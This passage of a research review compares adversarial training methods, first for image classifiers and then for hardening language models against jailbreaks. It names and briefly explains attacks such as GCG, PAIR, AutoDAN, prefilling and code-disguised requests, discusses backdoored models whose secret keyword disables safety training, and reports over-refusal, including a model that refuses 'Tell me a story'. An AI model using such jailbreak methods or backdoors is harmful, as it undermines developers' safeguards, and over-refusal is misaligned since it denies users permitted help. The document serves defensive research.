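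The random-label test rules out Pan's account, in which the training attack has no effect after a collapse and the network in effect trains on clean images. That would explain the rise in clean accuracy, but a perturbation with no effect couldn't make a network choose an arbitrary label 40% of the time, let alone 90%. The label explanation fits this result best, and a bending loss surface alone doesn't obviously predict it.

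He and colleagues also tried two penalties that make gradients agree. Aligning the gradient at the clean image with the one at a randomly perturbed image can prevent the collapse. Aligning it with the gradient at the FGSM image did not, although this ought to straighten the loss surface along the attack direction. They suggest that the network could still use the label information in the FGSM image. The two gradients can also agree while the loss surface bends between the two images, so this result is only suggestive.

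Wang and Zhang trained a network on single steps from the clean image toward the least-likely class. It scored 0.0% under PGD although no training perturbation used the true label, which is evidence that the collapse doesn't require a leak of the true label. The result doesn't rule out a broader explanation, in which the network recovers its own prediction from the perturbation.

Multi-step training can also collapse, so using a single step can't be the whole problem. He and colleagues found that, at a budget of 16, PGD training with a step size of 12 or more collapsed regardless of the number of steps. Kurakin and colleagues found no leaking with iterative attacks, but their step size was 1. Step size therefore seems to matter more than the number of steps. This is consistent with epsilon overfitting, though He and colleagues interpret their result as self-fitting.

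The order of events probably offers the best test. Pan found that agreement between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. Teymourian and colleagues measured the cosine between the input gradients before and after the step. In one run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. In He and colleagues' runs, random-label accuracy kept rising long after the collapse. The loss surface therefore appears to bend first, and the network gets better at reading labels later. But these measurements come from different runs, and He and colleagues tested for label reading only once per epoch. Running a random-label test every few batches during the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy drops in Pan's setup would settle much of this.

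Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) also investigated causes, but by changing the data instead of the attack. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, they induced a collapse by adding features to natural images that help a network classify them but aren't enough for robustness on their own. Easy but fragile class information can therefore trigger a collapse. This supports the idea of a shortcut, but because they put the information in the images, it doesn't show that the attack's own label supplies the shortcut.

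The label account therefore explains what a collapsed network does, especially at a budget of 16, better than it explains why the network collapsed.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

Pan and Yao benchmarked more than twenty methods, running each three times without extra data. They used label smoothing and weight averaging for every method, but also included PGD training without averaging. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 8, and training time on CIFAR-10.

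| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1,941 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 7,027 |

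Plain FGSM scores 37.3% here, against 0.00% in the LIET comparison. The averaged weights are the likely reason, since Pan found that they often stay robust for many epochs after a collapse or avoid it altogether. Plain FGSM training may still be collapsing despite the higher score.

Several single-step methods beat PGD training without averaging, but PGD training with averaging is a stronger baseline. Against it, LIET is half a point behind on CIFAR-10, 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 ahead on Tiny ImageNet, and it takes a little over a third of the time on CIFAR-10. NuAT does about as well as LIET on CIFAR-10 but worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets. Some methods are still unstable. The three runs with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points on CIFAR-10, and ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3.

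Chao Pan and Xin Yao built the benchmark and also helped develop LIET. The code is public, but an independent run would make the ranking more convincing.

Pan's preprint reports slightly better results than any fast method in the benchmark, with 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny ImageNet. The method penalizes the difference between clean and attacked outputs in two ways, and it resets the model to its averaged weights whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it, though Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. On the other two datasets the reset never took effect in the reported runs, so those gains come from the penalties and are not evidence for weight drift.

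## Targeted and untargeted adversaries in training language models

Adversarial training of language models mostly aims to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a bomb. An untargeted adversary raises the model's loss on the refusal, while a targeted adversary lowers the loss on a particular unwanted answer, such as one that begins to give the instructions.

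A classifier has a fixed number of wrong classes, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can depart from a particular refusal in countless ways. It could comply with the request, refuse with different wording or write nonsense. All three raise the loss on the original refusal, but only compliance is the failure developers worry about.

### The two objectives

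Let x be the prompt, y the desired answer and ŷ the unwanted one. The model's early layers, f, turn the prompt into hidden activations (long lists of numbers), and its later layers, g, turn those into probabilities for the next token. L is the negative log of the probability of an answer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds the perturbation δ to the hidden activations. Its untargeted form, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied to language models, is

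min over θ of E [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This is Mądry and colleagues' objective with the perturbation inside the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, replaced the inner problem with

δ* = argmin over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ)

The model still learns to output y under this perturbation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the change as aiming the perturbations at specific harmful behaviours.

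The adversary that Sheshadri and colleagues used against jailbreaks actually combines the two aims. It minimises

−log P(ŷ | x, δ) − log(1 − P(y | x, δ))

The first, targeted term makes the harmful answer more likely, and the second, untargeted term makes the refusal less likely. The slope of the second term with respect to log P(y) is P(y) / (1 − P(y)), which is 9 when the refusal has a probability of 0.9 and about 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. So once the refusal is unlikely, the untargeted term has little effect, and the attack mostly works by making the harmful answer more likely.

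### Tokens, embeddings and activations

A real attacker can usually change only the text of a prompt. The best-known automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is targeted because it searches for a string of tokens that makes a chosen harmful answer more likely when added to the request. An earlier training method, R2D2, trains on such strings. The search is slow because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts.

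Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, instead of the tokens themselves. Ten PGD steps on the embeddings take 20 forward and backward passes, whereas one R2D2 attack takes 2,570. The whole training run takes at least 299 times fewer passes than with R2D2. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also gives lower computation as the reason for preferring embeddings to tokens.

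The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so robustness to them might not protect against real prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between their models' losses under the embedding attack and under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a standard test would give for four data points, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, and their tests with real jailbreaks are more informative.

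Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations in a model's deeper layers. Casper and colleagues argue that these layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a perturbation there may trigger a failure even if nobody has found a prompt that does.

### Training without naming a failure

Casper and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-chat. They first trained it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight trojans, keywords that each make the model output a particular nonsense string. They then trained it on desirable examples only, with untargeted perturbations in the fourth of its 32 layers, and measured how well it forgot the undesirable text and the trojans. For comparison, they ran the same training with perturbed embeddings and with random noise in the activations.

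The trojans were the same in both experiments, but the results depended on the dataset. With one dataset, LAT gave a better trade-off than embedding perturbations for forgetting undesirable text but a worse one for forgetting the trojans. With the other, LAT did better on the trojans and about equally well on undesirable text. In some settings, all three kinds of training left a trojan more firmly in place.

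Results on images were better. LAT improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than pixel perturbations did, measured by the area under the curve. Casper and colleagues ran no jailbreak tests, however. They suggested that targeted adversaries might suit specific failures that developers can foresee.

### Training towards a harmful answer

Xhonneux and colleagues train models with a fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that", and a specific harmful answer for each request. Their first method, CAT, raises the probability of the refusal under attack, lowers that of the harmful answer, and trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The term that lowers the harmful answer's probability has no natural limit, and models stopped answering harmless requests when it was pushed too far, so Xhonneux and colleagues cap it.

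Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer under attack with the original model's odds without an attack. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the log of the ratio between the two odds. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest when the odds under attack are e², or about 7.4, times the original ones. Tying the loss to the original model discourages large changes in behaviour.

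The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and PAIR uses a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the request. The last two columns give the share of 40 harmless requests the model answered and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
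|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 38.9% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 38.3% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 54.3% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 50.7% |
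| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 60.3% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 56.7% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 61.7% |

(Xhonneux and colleagues' own table labels the Zephyr CAT row as CAPO, but their text and training settings describe CAT. Their text also gives 40% for R2D2 under PAIR.)

Robustness to GCG, the attack most like the training attack, improved in every case, but robustness to PAIR did not always improve. CAT left PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini unchanged and reduced it only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral. The training attacks still mattered. Gemma became 52.5 points more robust to GCG when trained with CAPO, but only 2.5 points more robust when trained with the same loss and no attacks.

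MMLU scores understate the loss of ordinary ability. They fell by at most 3.6 points in these CAT and CAPO runs, but scores on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers out of 10, fell by between 0.6 and 1.8. Adversarial training also led to refusals of harmless requests. The R2D2 model had the best MMLU score of the Zephyr models, yet it refused "Tell me a story", though it answered when the same request began with "Could you please". It had learned to refuse the commanding style of the harmful training requests, and it answered a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions.

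Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single attack step, with a step size equal to the budget. On Gemma, CAPO with one step reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, a larger reduction than with ten steps, but it also reduced the model's ordinary ability slightly more. They saw no sign of the collapse that affects single-step training on images, although they tested this only with GCG on one small model. They left an untargeted version, in which the attack makes the refusal less likely, to future work.

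### The direct comparison

Sheshadri and colleagues come closest to a clean test of the two adversaries. They perturbed four layers at once, each with its own budget, and only at the positions of the prompt. Their full method also uses embedding perturbations and refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B-instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters, it gave these attack success rates:

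| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training, embedding perturbations and targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| *MMLU score* | *63.8%* | *63.9%* | *61.3%* |

Prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer, AutoPrompt is another search over tokens, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of compliance. The perturbations reduced every success rate that refusal training had left above zero, but they also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The success rates depend heavily on the program that judges the answers. PAIR's success rate against the original model rose from 8.9% to 54.0% when a different judge was used.

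They then replaced the targeted adversary with one that only made the refusal less likely. Training against this untargeted adversary did less harm to general performance. The resulting model's robustness was comparable or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against prefilling and GCG.

A plausible reason is that these two attacks push the model towards the start of a harmful answer, as the targeted adversary does. An untargeted adversary could use its budget on other ways to avoid the refusal. This would resemble the ImageNet result in which training with random targets helped mainly against random-target tests. AutoPrompt fits the explanation less well because it also searches for tokens that produce a chosen answer. However, refusal training alone had already cut its success rate to 1.0%, so there was little left to gain.

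The experiment compares an adversary that has both terms with one that has only the second. Adding the target term helped against some attacks, but the experiment didn't include an adversary with only that term. Sheshadri and colleagues used a target-only adversary in other experiments on making models forget knowledge.

### How much the target has to specify

Researchers defend the untargeted adversary by arguing that developers can't list every failure in advance. A targeted adversary needs a description of the failure, but a rough one can be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues showed this on five models with backdoors, in which a secret keyword turned off the model's safety training. The adversary's target was harmful text from a separate public dataset, and the researchers used neither the keyword nor examples of the behaviour it triggered.

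They repaired the models with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, with and without LAT. A separate model scored the safety of the answers when the keyword was present. For one of the five models, the score was −12.9 before the repair, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with LAT. LAT greatly improved the result for all five. It reduced MMLU scores by about a point or less in nine of ten comparisons with ordinary preference training, and by 2.3 points in the other.

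This contrasts with Casper and colleagues' mixed results on trojans, but the experiments involved different failures. Their trojans produced nonsense strings, which an adversary targeting harmful text would probably not have elicited. A targeted adversary can find an unknown trigger if the developers know roughly what behavior it causes, but unfamiliar kinds of output remain a problem.

Training against a precisely known target doesn't guarantee complete removal either. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to forget hazardous biology, using perturbations that brought the unwanted text back. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 62.5% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, whereas the same training without perturbations lowered it only to 37.4%. But after they retrained the models on two examples for up to 20 steps, the scores rose to 55.4% for the model that had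 been trained with perturbations and 63.0% for the one trained without them.

Developers of narrower tools often know in advance which failure they want to prevent. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses LAT to keep three models of seven to nine billion parameters from leaking information. It perturbs the activations of four layers with eight PGD steps and trains the model to make a specified leak unlikely despite the perturbation.

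### Attacks without a fixed answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that targeting a fixed harmful answer makes training too narrow. Real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful output, including role-play, code and text in other languages, but a single targeted perturbation mostly produces plain compliance.

Chen and colleagues' adversary has neither a refusal nor a harmful answer in its objective. It learns a set of directions, adds each to the activations of an early layer, and measures the average shift each causes in a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. It then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. Two perpendicular shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2, while two identical ones have a norm of about 1.41, so the objective favours shifts that are large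 and different from one another. The method resembles virtual adversarial training, which also needs no label. Since the model normally refuses harmful requests, a large change in its behaviour often means compliance, and Chen and colleagues found that the perturbed models complied more as the optimisation went on.

They compared the method with several others, including targeted LAT and ReFAT. ReFAT shifts the activations by the average difference between harmless and harmful requests, which weakens refusal without specifying a harmful answer. The second column below gives each method's average score for harmful compliance over seven jailbreaks, where lower is better. CodeChameleon, one of the seven, hides the request in a coding task. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

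| Model and training | Average jailbreak score | CodeChameleon | Over-refusal | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 18.9 | 16.7% | 74.0% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
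| ReFAT | 7.2 | 18.7 | 29.9% | 61.5% |
| Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
| Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| ReFAT | 12.1 | 22.3 | 3.6% | 56.4% |
| Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

Targeted LAT still reduced the average jailbreak score by more than half on every model, but it hardly helped against CodeChameleon. It also had the highest over-refusal on all three models. On Llama-3, it refused 38.4% of the suspicious-looking requests, although Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 99.8% compliance with ordinary harmless requests on the same base model. The two figures don't conflict, because the training data and the requests differ, but an easy test of helpfulness can miss frequent over-refusal.

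Targeted LAT, which gives the adversary a specific harmful answer to aim for, had no consistent advantage over ReFAT. ReFAT was slightly better on two models and slightly worse on the third. This counts against the idea that robustness must be vague without a specific target. It is only indirect evidence about untargeted adversaries, because ReFAT takes its perturbation from averages, and no method in the comparison raises the loss on the refusal.

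The target-free method has the best average on all three models, but its developers ran the comparison. Its training data also include 1,000 requests from the collection used to test over-refusal, though none of the test requests themselves. If the other methods didn't use training requests from that collection, this would explain part of the target-free method's advantage on that test.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of the perturbations. In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B, training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked much better than training with a single targeted direction. Going beyond 64 directions therefore seems to add little. But moving from one to 64 changes the number of perturbations as well as their variety, and it replaces a targeted perturbation with target-free ones. A run with 64 similar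 directions would help separate variety from number, and a run with 64 different harmful answers as targets would test whether fixed targets are the problem.
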